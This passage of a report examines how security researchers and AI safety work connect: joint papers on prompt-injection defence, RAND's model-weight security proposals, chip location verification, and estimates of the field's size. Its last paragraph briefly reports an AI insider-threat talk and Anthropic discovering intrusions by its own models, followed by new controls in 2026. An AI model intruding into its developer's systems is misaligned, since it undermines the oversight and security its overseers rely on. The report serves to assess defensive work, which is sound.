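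Chaver thinks policy organisations such as RAND produce good proposals, but that there are few technical organisations outside the AI companies to turn them into working systems. She does not expect grants to individuals to fill this gap. Start-ups could help, but the protection customers will pay for today may fall well short of what a model would need against a hostile government. She calls her investigation relatively shallow and the opinions her own, and Coefficient Giving has an interest in attracting applicants. Her distinction between proposing a defence and building one still helps in judging what the meetings achieve.

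### Joint papers, adopted proposals and hires

Joint authorship is the easiest sign of cooperation to check. A 2025 AISec paper by researchers from Berkeley, Anthropic and Google, including Carlini and David Wagner, describes a defence against prompt injection. Wagner had chaired Carlini's thesis committee, so the workshop did not introduce them, but the paper shows that security researchers keep working together after some of them move to AI companies. The poster by Abruzzo, Nanda and their colleagues is better evidence of a connection between the two fields, though nothing indicates that the AI Village brought them together.

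Proposals from security specialists have also changed companies' policies and products. Chaver reports that RAND's work on securing model weights became a voluntary industry standard and appears in the safety policies of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. She also reports that the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, was the first to publicly promote verifying the location of AI chips, an idea that the Trump administration's AI Action Plan later mentioned and NVIDIA then developed as a feature. The NVIDIA feature is stronger evidence of a change in practice than the safety policies are, since a company can cite a standard without meeting it, and Stelling and colleagues found that such policies contain few measurable commitments.

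The forums report attendance and the training programmes list mentors, but figures for how many security professionals later took jobs in AI safety are hard to find. The nearest substitute is Chaver's estimate of the field's size. She thinks that about 120 people, fewer than the Las Vegas forum could hold, have done significant work on the problems in her shortlist as they bear on existential risk, equivalent to perhaps 40 to 60 working full time. She counted organisations and guessed the number of contributors at each, and says she probably missed some independent and unpublished work.

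Ideas can spread quickly in a small field, and 80,000 Hours says that many of its organisations write papers together or share offices. But knowing about a danger did not ensure protection from it. Jason Clinton, Anthropic's head of information security, spoke at the Las Vegas forum where Shlegeris explained the insider threat from AI, and within a year Anthropic discovered the intrusions by its own models. Meetings may have prevented other failures that nobody knows about, but the controls that Anthropic, OpenAI and the UK institute announced in 2026 followed the incidents.
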